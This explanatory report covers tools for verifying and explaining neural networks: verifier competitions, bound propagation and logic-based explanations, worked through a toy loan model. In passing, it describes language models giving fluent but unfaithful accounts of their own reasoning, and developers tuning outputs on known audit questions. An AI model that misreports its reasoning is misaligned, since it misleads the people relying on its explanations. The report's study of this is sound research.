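# Automated tools for analysing and explaining machine-learning systems: what they can do and where they fail

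## What counts as a reliable explanation of a machine-learning system?

Explainable artificial intelligence is a research field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. A neighbouring field, neural-network verification, uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network will behave. Both fields produce software that takes a trained model, or a way to query one, and returns a proof, a set of scores, a diagram or text.

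Explaining a program's output used to be easier. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, used rules written by people and could list the ones that had led to a diagnosis. A neural network has no such rules to list. Training adjusts its numbers (called parameters or weights) until its outputs fit a set of examples, and the resulting network can be very accurate even when nobody can state the rule behind its outputs.

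### Models, features and solvers

Mathematically, a model is a function that takes the values of its input variables, called features, and returns an output. In lending, the features might be an applicant's income, debts and repayment history, and the output might be a decision to approve or refuse the loan.

Later comparisons use a small loan model invented for illustration. It has three yes/no features and approves applicants who have a steady income AND (no past default OR a guarantor). It therefore approves three of the eight possible combinations of answers. Applicant A has a steady income, no past default and a guarantor. Applicant B has a steady income and no past default, but no guarantor. The model approves both.

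Most models of practical interest do not fit on one line. A neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. In a ReLU unit (short for rectified linear unit) that function is max(0, x), so a negative sum becomes zero and a positive sum goes through unchanged. One such unit is enough for the loan model. Let *s*, *d* and *g* stand for steady income, no past default and a guarantor, each with the value 1 if true and 0 if false:

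h = max(0, 1 − d − g)

score = s − h

The model approves when the score is above 0.5. The unit's output *h* equals 1 only for an applicant who has neither a clean record nor a guarantor, and it then cancels the point for steady income. A and B both score 1.

ReLU units suit mathematical analysis because each has just two modes, zero or pass-through. Once the mode of every unit is known, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, which a solver can handle. A solver is a general program that decides whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. SAT solvers accept constraints on true/false variables, SMT solvers add arithmetic and other theories, and MILP solvers accept linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. To check that the loan network never approves anyone without steady income, an analyst would give the solver the two equations, set *s* to 0 and require a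 score above 0.5. Since *h* is never negative, the score cannot rise above 0, so the constraints have no solution, which proves that the network never approves such an applicant.

This is difficult because a network with 100 ReLU units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of modes, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. A solver can finish only if it rules out huge groups of combinations in one step.

### Three requests that go by one name

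People who want a model "explained" can mean different things. Some want a proof that it always behaves in a certain way. This requires a specification, which states the behaviour precisely, usually as a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs, such as "for every applicant without steady income, the output is a refusal". A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a model meets a specification or to find an input for which the model violates the specification.

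An applicant who has been refused wants to know why the model gave that output. A developer or regulator may want to know how the model works in general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) calls an account of a single decision a local explanation and an account of the whole model a global explanation.

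For the loan model, the one-line rule answers everyone's question. With larger models, different questions need different explanations. A proof that nobody without steady income gets a loan does not explain why B was approved, and a correct explanation of B's approval does not show whether the model would approve an absurd loan for some odd combination of features that no applicant has yet presented. Global explanations are often approximations, in which a tool fits a simpler, readable model to the original. The simpler model can agree with the original on nearly all applicants and still differ on the one who is complaining.

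Some researchers prefer to avoid the problem by using only models that people can read directly, such as small decision trees. Phillips and colleagues report sources on both sides of the dispute over whether this reduces accuracy, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known critic of the view that it must. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs to be verified. They give the example of attention, the weighting that a language network places on different words of its input. Researchers had treated those weights as an explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on it.

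### Access to the weights, or only to the answers

Tools differ in how much access to the model they require. With black-box access, a user can submit inputs and read the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the intermediate values inside the network), the gradients (how the output responds to small changes) and the ability to train the model further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists the techniques each level permits. Test sets and hand-made attacks need only queries, while any study of the network's internal mechanisms needs weights and activations. Verifiers of the kind described above also need the weights. Logic-based explanation tools exist for both levels of access. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) separates "model-aware" explanations, which start from a logical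 representation of the model, from "model-agnostic" ones, which start from a sample of its behaviour.

How much we can learn from a model's answers alone depends on the number of possible inputs. Eight queries cover every possible applicant in the loan model. With thirty yes/no features there would be more than a billion possible applicants, and real features such as income take many more than two values. Testers can then check only a sample, so their conclusions depend on the sample and who chose it. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the outputs on those questions without fixing the flaw. They also found that, up to early 2024, outside audits of the leading proprietary systems had relied mainly on black-box access.

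*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for queries because they show how the system behaves from end to end without requiring the auditor to understand how it was built. The paper therefore treats black-box access as the minimum an audit requires, which is compatible with Casper's view that it is not enough. An auditor with the weights can reason about inputs that nobody has tried, while queries to the running product also test the parts of the system outside the model.

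### Faithful and convincing explanations

An explanation can persuade its reader and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction. They imagine a tool that explains a text classifier's answers by highlighting random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better at their task with this tool, because the silly-looking punctuation highlights would make them doubt the classifier's wrong answers. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answers.

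Readers cannot detect a plausible but unfaithful explanation just by reading it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. In the worst case that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with plausible but unfaithful reasons, and believes the model based its prediction on them.

Language models make the problem worse because they produce fluent reasons on request. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that training on people's ratings of answers could work against faithful self-explanation. Faithfulness is also hard to measure. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still depend on indirect tests based on different assumptions, and the results can vary by task and model. *A Comprehensive Survey on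 Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that work on factual errors also uses "faithful" for a different property, namely that an output sticks to the user's input.

"Faithful" is also ambiguous, because an explanation can match the function a model computes or the steps it takes to compute it. The loan model could run as a line of logic, as the one-unit network above, or as a stored table of eight answers, and all three would compute the same function. A statement about which conditions guarantee approval is therefore true of all three or of none, whereas a statement about the intermediate steps may be true of only one. Verifiers and logic-based explainers produce statements about the function, while tools that read a network's internals try to describe the steps.

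Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or regions of the input. Their argument is sound for approximations, but it applies less well to a logical guarantee about the function the model computes, because such a guarantee either holds or fails.

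### NIST's four principles

The NIST report proposes four principles for systems that somebody intends, or is obliged, to make explainable:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output", or accurately reflects the system's process.
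- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which it was designed, and only when it has sufficient confidence in its output.

Phillips and colleagues deliberately made the explanation principle so easy to satisfy that even a false and unreadable reason would meet it. Explanation accuracy is close to what others call faithfulness. They distinguish it from decision accuracy because a system can make the right decision but give a wrong account of how it did so. They also accept that accuracy and meaningfulness can conflict. A tornado warning, for example, omits nearly everything about why the forecasters issued it, which is the right amount of detail for people who need to take cover. Under the knowledge-limits principle, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird.

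People do not reliably meet this standard either. The report cites experiments on "choice blindness", in which participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. Software should not be held to a standard that people are wrongly assumed to meet, but an inaccurate explanation is still of little use to a refused applicant. The principles are a framework for starting to measure explanations. They set no pass marks and are separate from the legal duties to explain that some lenders and other operators have. The report also states that they do not apply to how a system is used during deployment.

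### The model and the deployed system

Deployment matters because people use a model as part of a larger system. The deployed system includes the model, hardware, numerical libraries, data processing, decision thresholds and other components. In the loan case, a program or clerk has to decide whether an applicant's payslips count as "steady income". The proof that the model refuses everyone without steady income would still hold if that step misjudged half the applicants, but the deployed system could then approve people who have no steady income.

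Law and industry have been slow to distinguish AI models from AI systems. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and found the boundary between the two often ambiguous. They propose defining the model as the trained parameters and their architecture. The interface, configuration and any other components belong to the system, including the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator sets for every conversation. Courts have also had to deal with this distinction. When the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, were prosecuted in China for obscene output, the court placed the fault with the application's developer and not with the underlying model, because components around the model had elicited the material.

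A machine-learning system also includes the arithmetic of the computer that runs it. Many verification methods assume exact real numbers, but computers round. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the organisers checked the tools' counterexamples with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. They acknowledge that whether a counterexample very close to the boundary counts as valid may still depend on numerical details of execution.

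### Five kinds of tool and four questions about them

Current tools fall into five kinds:

- Neural-network verifiers take a network and a specification, and try to prove the specification or find a counterexample.
- Logic-based explainers search for a set of features, with none to spare, whose values alone guarantee the prediction (an abductive explanation), or for a set, again with none to spare, whose values could change so that the prediction changes (a contrastive explanation).
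- Feature-scoring tools such as SHAP and LIME compute a feature attribution, a score for each feature that is meant to express its contribution to one prediction.
- Tools for reading a language model's internals look for directions in its activations that correspond to recognisable concepts, and trace how these influence the output.
- Self-explanation needs no separate program: the language model writes out reasons, either after its answer or before it, as a "chain of thought".

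*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) describes logic-based abductive explanations as answers to "why this class?" and contrastive explanations as answers to "why not another?". *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that abductive explanations are also called "prime implicant explanations" and "sufficient reasons".

Four questions help to judge how mature any of these tools is:

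1. Does the output carry a guarantee?
2. What is the largest model handled?
3. Is there maintained software that outsiders have tested?
4. Is use on a deployed system documented?

A verification tool is sound if everything it declares proven is true, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property of the kind it handles. A sound tool may still return "unknown" most of the time, and a method that is sound in theory can have bugs in its code. The VNN-COMP rules account for such bugs by awarding 10 points for a correct result and deducting 150 for an incorrect one.

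There is no common unit for the size of a machine-learning system. The number of features may limit a logic-based explainer, the number of ReLU units may limit a verifier, and developers describe language models by their number of parameters. The largest size a tool has handled also means little without the property it proved or the explanation it computed, because an easy question about a large network can take less work than a hard question about a small one.

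Outside testing means that people other than the developers ran the software. Ladner and colleagues describe how the organisers of the 2026 competition ran all eleven teams' tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost, using installation scripts that had to work without the developers' help. Few other kinds of explanation tool are tested so strictly. Documented use is a higher standard, which requires a published account of a particular system whose operator relies on the tool's output. An experiment on a bank's old loan records does not meet this standard.

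## Can software prove how a neural network will behave?

Software can prove precisely stated properties of small neural networks. A verification query consists of a network, a range for each input and a condition on the outputs. The condition describes a violation of the property. In the loan example, the solver searched for an approved applicant without steady income. If the verifier finds an input in the range that meets the condition, the property is false. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

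The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to produce its turn advisories, and in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues built a solver called Reluplex to check them. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, which describe the position and movement of two aircraft. It has one output for each of five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest value. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, one of which requires that the network not choose "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

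The same researchers later checked four of the properties on all 45 networks. The other six properties each concern a single network, so there are 186 queries, each pairing one network with one property. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In that competition, three verifiers each answered all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The property held in 139 queries, and the verifiers found a counterexample in each of the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

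### Why no method is always fast

Verifying ReLU networks is an NP-complete problem, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, which covers tools for networks that control machines. Running the network on a claimed counterexample quickly shows whether it is real, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

The usual argument for this is that logic puzzles can be built into networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", where each letter is 0 or 1. For this condition, the unit max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. Network inputs can also be fractions, so for each variable x between 0 and 1 the network computes x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. An input that makes all these terms zero is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that always answered quickly would therefore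 solve every such puzzle quickly, and computer scientists have looked for a way to do that since the 1970s without finding one.

Worst cases can be rare, though. The 2025 competition included 100 networks built on this principle from random puzzles with up to 100 variables, and three verifiers gave correct answers for all of them.

### Exact encodings

Reluplex and other exact methods translate the network into constraints for a solver. The weighted sums are linear equations already, so only the ReLU units need work. For a unit with input z and output r, an SMT solver accepts the statement "either z ≥ 0 and r = z, or z ≤ 0 and r = 0". For a MILP solver, which needs linear inequalities, the encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and uses two numbers l and u (l below zero, u above) between which z must lie:

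r ≥ 0,  r ≥ z,  r ≤ u·a,  r ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces r = z, and setting a = 0 forces r = 0. The solver then looks for values of all the variables that describe a counterexample.

Reluplex delayed choosing each unit's mode, which is either to pass its input through or to output zero. It solved the linear part first, repaired units whose outputs were inconsistent with their inputs, and fixed the mode only of units that repeatedly needed repair. Exact solving gives the right answer if it finishes, but how long it takes depends heavily on the upper and lower bounds on each unit's input. If the analyst can show that a unit's input is never negative, the unit always passes it through and the solver doesn't have to choose a mode. Later verifiers therefore used much of their computation to calculate tight bounds.

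### Bounds, on a small example

Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5. (It is true: y is the distance between x₁ and x₂, which is at most 1.)

The method that needs the least computation calculates an interval of possible values for each unit in the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1, as does the second's. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, which is correct but too weak to prove the property. The method does not account for the fact that the two units cannot both be active, since x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ have opposite signs.

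Linear bounds keep some of that information. If a unit's input z lies between −1 and 1, its output is at most (z + 1)/2, a straight line that meets the ReLU curve at both ends. If d is x₁ − x₂, the first unit's output is at most (d + 1)/2 and the second's is at most (1 − d)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, d cancels and y ≤ 1, which proves the property in one pass.

Most networks are harder to verify this way. The error from replacing the curve with a line grows as it passes through further layers, and after several layers the bounds may be useless. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 never rises above the ReLU curve, so it gives a valid lower bound, and the slope can be adjusted within that range. The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, tunes these slopes with the same kind of gradient calculation that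 people use to train networks.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too weak, the verifier splits the problem into cases. With only intervals for the example above, it could consider x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₂ separately. In the first case, d lies between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs d, the second outputs 0, and y ≤ 1. By symmetry, y ≤ 1 in the second case too. Both cases satisfy y ≤ 1.5, so the property holds everywhere.

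One split decided both units here because their inputs are exact opposites. If a network added up this same expression for ten separate pairs of inputs, the signs of the ten differences would be independent, and deciding every unit would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches. Each undecided unit can double the number of branches. Fifty can produce about 10¹⁵, which would take about 35 years to check at a million per second.

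Verifiers avoid most of this work by recalculating the bounds after each split. If the bounds prove the property in a branch, the verifier drops that branch and everything below it. For networks with few inputs, splitting the input ranges can also take less computation than splitting on units. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes a recent addition to α,β-CROWN that uses the linear bounds to cut away parts of a branch that cannot contain a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues report that this addition can reduce both the problem size and the running time by more than half when the task is to prove that a controller is stable.

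The difficulty of a proof depends on how the network computes its function as well as on the function itself. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it has more undecided units but gives identical outputs. On a 2025 benchmark that included such rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the queries and the French verifier PyRAT solved 35%.

### Results from the competitions

VNN-COMP gives each tool a set of instances, each consisting of one network, one specification and one time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, with a total limit of about six hours. The organisers scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which stops a benchmark with a thousand easy instances from deciding the result. In 2025 the regular track consisted of the 16 benchmarks that at least half the participants voted for, so the maximum score was 1,600. Another 9 benchmarks went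 into an extended track. Eight teams entered and one withdrew.

| Place | Verifier | Developed at | Score | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and partners | 1,566.9 | 2,575 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 1,430.2 | 2,437 |
| 3 | PyRAT | CEA-List, France | 1,228.4 | 2,092 |
| 4 | CORA | Technical University of Munich | 987.2 | 1,872 |
| 5 | NNV | Vanderbilt University | 796.4 | 1,101 |
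| 6 | nnenum | Stony Brook University | 740.3 | 1,596 |
| 7 | SobolBox | IIT Gandhinagar | 593.3 | 1,439 |

The scaling helps explain how NNV finished above nnenum despite solving almost 500 fewer instances. Their order reverses when the organisers allow a small numerical tolerance in counterexamples.

α,β-CROWN solved about 95% of the roughly 2,700 regular instances. Two features of the test set pull that figure in opposite directions. Forty per cent of the instances come from a single benchmark of very small text classifiers, all of which it solved. On the other hand, some proposers had removed the queries that a simple method could already prove, so the share of ordinary queries that a verifier can answer may be higher than the share it solved on those benchmarks.

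The 2026 competition, which ended in Lisbon in July, had thirteen tools and 3,618 instances in 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. A Stony Brook team produced the second-place verifier, Vibecheck, in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth.

Experts prepare these entries, and some tune them for each benchmark, so a newcomer with the same software may do worse. Ladner and colleagues include a tool, SuperSimple, meant to show what a non-expert could expect. It searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries linear bounds, and stops if neither works. It came ninth, ahead of four other tools.

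### How large the networks are

The networks in the 2025 benchmarks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table gives a selection.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| safeNLP | Sorting sentences into two classes | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Turn advisories for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
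| ViT | Classifying images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| TLL Verify Bench | Artificial test functions | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| cGAN | Generating images of a car ahead | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| VGGNet-16 | Classifying images | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

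A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard the network is to verify. Five tools solved every query in the TLL benchmark, whose networks have up to 67 million parameters, because those networks have only two inputs and most of their weights are zero. The image networks in the ViT benchmark are about a thousand times smaller than the largest TLL network, yet the best verifier left more than a third of the queries on them unsolved.

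One benchmark tests 18 properties of VGGNet-16, an image classifier from 2014. The verification tool α,β-CROWN proved 17 of them and found a counterexample to the other, while nnenum solved 15 and PyRAT 14. Some properties let one pixel vary, and others let all 150,528 input values vary at once. The benchmark's description does not give the size of the changes, which matters because almost any classifier keeps its answer if the changes are small enough. Other benchmarks use very small changes. For example, MetaRoom, which tests object recognition by indoor robots, moves the camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

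The ViT networks are vision transformers, which are related to the networks behind today's language models but have two or three layers and three attention heads. They classify only about 60% of their test images correctly. The queries allow each colour value to change by 1/255 of its range. Current language models have dozens of layers and billions of parameters, so a result on these networks is weak evidence about language models.

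In the text benchmark, safeNLP, the verifier examines only a classifier with 128 hidden units, not a language model. An existing model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. The classifier then sorts the embeddings into two classes, such as questions that ask whether the user is talking to a robot and questions that do not. To build a query, the benchmark's developers reworded a sentence in various ways, embedded every version, and drew the smallest box that contained all the embeddings. α,β-CROWN proved 433 boxes and found counterexamples in 647. But a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside a box that the verifier has proved.

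Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but this reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes that ordinary networks classify with well over 90% accuracy. One network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and for 66.0% the verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per colour value would alter the correct answer. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for the corresponding network were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even with this training, α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second time limit on 2,994 of 60,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

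### Networks that control a machine

All the queries so far concern a single pass through a network. A network that controls a machine runs repeatedly, and each output affects its next input. The ARCH-COMP competition tests tools on such closed loops. The tools start from a set of possible states, calculate every output the controller could give, work out where the machine could be a moment later, and repeat.

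One of the twelve ARCH-COMP benchmarks in 2026 is VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. It uses nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 units. The specification requires the two aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds, whatever acceleration the pilot chooses within the advised range. The other aircraft starts about 130 feet below the pilot's, which is descending at one of four speeds.

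Some tools cannot follow all of the pilot's choices, so the rules let them assume a single acceleration at each step. Sasaki and colleagues report that when the pilot always took the middle option, CORA verified the two slower descents and found violations for the two faster ones. When the pilot always took the option that brought the aircraft closest at that moment, only the slowest descent was safe. This does not prove that the slowest descent meets the full specification, because a choice that keeps the aircraft farther apart at one step could bring them closer together later.

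Across all twelve benchmarks, CORA verified 14 of 23 instances, falsified 7 and left 2 unresolved, though it verified one of the 14 only after shrinking the set of starting states. In one unresolved instance, a spacecraft docking controller looked stable in simulation, but the calculated set of possible positions kept growing because each step loosened the bounds from the step before. Verification time also depended on training, with CORA needing 412 seconds for a conventionally trained robot controller and about two seconds for one trained to tolerate uncertainty.

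### Choosing what to prove

A proof is only as useful as its specification, and many image benchmarks use the same one, called local robustness. For a given image x and a small number ε, it requires that

class(x′) = class(x) for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

Here i runs over the colour values of the image. This property is popular because it can be written down without defining what a cat looks like, since a slightly altered picture of a cat should still count as a cat. But each proof covers only images close to one particular image, so proving the property for a thousand test images does not guarantee how the network will classify the next photograph from the camera.

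"Gives safe advice" is much harder to put into a formula. For VerticalCAS, the researchers had to specify a near-collision zone, equations of motion and what the pilot may do. They also had to assume that the other aircraft flew at a constant height, which real aircraft don't always do. Collision avoidance is still an easy case, because distance is a number and everyone agrees that more of it is better. The safeNLP developers cite harmful medical advice from chatbots as a motive, but no formula for harmful advice exists, and the property they could state concerns boxes of embeddings.

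One of several partial solutions is to state rules that any good answer must satisfy, without defining that answer. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, with rules about which way the estimate may move when sensor readings shift. A power-grid benchmark tests whether a network's proposed settings respect the physical limits of generators and lines, within a tolerance. Such rules can exclude absurd outputs, but a network could satisfy all of them and still be wrong.

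Another approach is to use a second network to define the realistic inputs. In the aircraft-taxiing benchmark, a generator network turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for the surroundings, into a camera image for the controller. The verifier then covers every image the generator can produce, a more varied set than slightly altered copies of one photograph. But nobody has proved that the generator's images match what a real camera would record.

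Some useful properties involve comparing two runs of the same network. For example, a bank might want to prove that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, all else being equal. The competition's older specification language, VNN-LIB 1.0, could not express this directly. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, allows several networks and linear relations between them, and that most competing tools could already handle most benchmarks written in it. The new version makes such properties easier to write down, but someone still has to decide which ones a bank's model should have.

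### Probabilistic guarantees

Tools can analyse larger models if the user accepts a result that holds for most inputs rather than all. NNV and its successor n2v offer this through a statistical method called conformal prediction. The tool runs the network on randomly drawn inputs and records how far each output is from a prediction. It then picks a bound that only a small share of these distances exceed. For a new input from the same distribution, the distance will stay within that bound with a probability the user chose in advance. The amount of computation depends on how many times the tool runs the network, not on the number of ReLU modes.

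Testing a network on random inputs can show that violations of a property are rare, but not that there are none. If 3,000 such inputs produce no violation, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one input in a thousand violates the property. But if one input in a million violates it, 3,000 samples will miss every violation 99.7% of the time. That may be acceptable for random sensor noise, but it is a poor defence against an attacker, who will search for the bad inputs. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled from, which may differ from the distribution in use.

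SobolBox, which placed seventh in 2025, also works from samples. It spreads them evenly over the input range, then refines them by searching near the extremes. Its developer describes its "proven" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. On the 100 networks built from logic puzzles, where a violation can occur at just one combination of inputs, the organisers gave it 33 penalties for wrong or unsupported answers.

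### How mature are verifiers?

1. Does the output carry a guarantee? Yes, and a strong one: "proven" by a sound verifier covers every input in the specified range. It applies to the network as a mathematical function, and bugs or rounding can still produce a wrong verdict. The probabilistic methods offer less.

2. What is the largest model handled? VGGNet-16, with 138 million parameters, on 18 queries. On queries selected to be hard, the best verifier still fails on transformers with fewer than 80,000.

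3. Is there maintained software that outsiders have tested? Yes. VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020, and most of the leading tools are open source, although several rely on commercial software such as the solver Gurobi. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates an interface that has brought the winning verifier to MATLAB users since release R2026a.

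4. Is use on a deployed system documented? The competition reports describe no operator that relies on a verifier for a system in service, and the MathWorks page is a worked example. Collins Aerospace comes closest, but it offered its networks as a realistic case for future avionics.

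## Can logic solvers compute explanations that are guaranteed correct?

Logic solvers can compute explanations that are guaranteed correct for some kinds of model. A logic-based explainer uses the same solvers as a verifier, but it starts from a single prediction and searches for features whose values were enough to produce it. In *Trustable Explainable AI* (2026), Marques-Silva reviews the field, much of which he and his co-authors developed.

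### Two definitions

Suppose a model κ receives an applicant's feature values v and makes the prediction κ(v). A set X of features is sufficient for that prediction if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set with no feature to spare, so removing any one of them breaks the guarantee. A set Y of features can change the prediction if

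there is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

A contrastive explanation is a set that can change the prediction, again with no feature to spare.

"Every input" includes inputs that look nothing like the applicant's, which makes explanations longer and harder to compute.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find an abductive explanation starts with all the applicant's values fixed. The program frees one feature, and the solver checks whether the prediction can now change. If it can, the program fixes that feature again and keeps it in the explanation. Otherwise the program leaves the feature free. It then moves on to the next one.

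Applicant A has a steady income, no past default and a guarantor, and the model approves anyone with a steady income who also has either of the other two. If the program takes the features in that order, it makes three checks:

| Feature freed | Values still fixed | Change that leads to a refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | No default, guarantor | Loss of steady income | Keep |
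| No past default | Income, guarantor | None | Drop |
| Guarantor | Income | A past default and no guarantor | Keep |

The explanation is {income, guarantor}. If the program frees the guarantor before the clean record, it drops the guarantor and returns {income, no default}, which is also correct.

One pass is enough because fixing more features can never break a guarantee. If the guarantee depended on a feature while many others were fixed, it still depends on that feature after some of the others are freed. The number of solver calls therefore equals the number of features, which is 784 for a small image of 28 by 28 pixels. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, describes a faster variant that tests groups of features by binary search. The speedup is largest when the explanation is short compared with the total number of features.

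No feature can be dropped from the result, but a different explanation may be shorter. Suppose another lender approves anyone who owns a home, and also anyone with both an income and a guarantor. For an applicant with all three, a program that tries dropping home ownership first will return {income, guarantor}, although {home} alone guarantees approval.

### Why one set of explanations determines the other

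Applicant A has two contrastive explanations. The first is {income}, because losing the steady income would lead to a refusal. The second is {no default, guarantor}, because losing both the clean record and the guarantor would also lead to a refusal. Losing only one of these two would change nothing, because A would still have the other.

Each of A's abductive explanations shares at least one feature with each of these sets. Mathematicians call such a set a hitting set. To hit both {income} and {no default, guarantor}, a set must contain income and at least one of the other two features. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {income, no default} and {income, guarantor}, which are A's abductive explanations. The relationship also holds in reverse, because a set that hits both abductive explanations must contain either income or both of the other features.

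For every model, a set of features X is sufficient for a prediction exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If X contains no feature from some contrastive explanation, all the features in that explanation are free, and changing them can change the prediction, so X is not sufficient. Conversely, if X is not sufficient, some change to the features outside X alters the prediction, so those features must include a whole contrastive explanation.

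Applicant B has a steady income, no past default and no guarantor. B's only abductive explanation is {income, no default}, and B's contrastive explanations are {income} and {no default}.

Programs use this relationship to list every abductive and contrastive explanation of a prediction, but one list can be far longer than the other. Suppose a model requires at least one of two documents in each of ten categories. If an applicant supplies all twenty documents, the prediction has ten contrastive explanations, one per category, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 abductive ones.

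Contrastive explanations are often more useful to someone the model has refused. An applicant with a steady income, a past default and no guarantor has the contrastive explanations {guarantor} and {no default}, and can act on the first by finding a guarantor. But the definition only identifies which features to change, not by how much. If the explanation is {income} and income is numeric, the income needed to change the decision might be far beyond the applicant's reach.

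### Which models are practical

*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) sorts model families by how hard it is to compute one explanation. The table lists the main families.

| Model family | Computing one abductive explanation |
|---|---|
| Decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers, monotonic models | Polynomial time |
| Decision lists, random forests, boosted trees | Hard in the worst case, but usually practical |
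| Neural networks, Bayesian networks | Hard, and practical only for small models |

A decision tree is easy to check because the program can go through its end points one by one. For each end point with a different prediction, the program checks whether the fixed values rule out the path that leads there. The fixed values are sufficient if they rule out every such path. The work grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

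Monotonic models, such as the loan model, are easier still. In these models, a better value of any feature never hurts the applicant. To check whether a set of features is sufficient for an approval, the program gives every feature outside the set its worst value and runs the model once.

A random forest contains many decision trees that vote, and a boosted-tree model adds up their scores. A counterexample must now be one applicant who follows a suitable path in many trees at once, and those paths may require conflicting incomes. Finding such an applicant calls for a solver. Marques-Silva credits better logical encodings and fast solvers with making "fairly complex" ensembles explainable. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), who are outside his group, similarly note in *EXPLAINER* that the tree-based models in this field are often of moderate size and that SAT solvers have successfully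 explained them.

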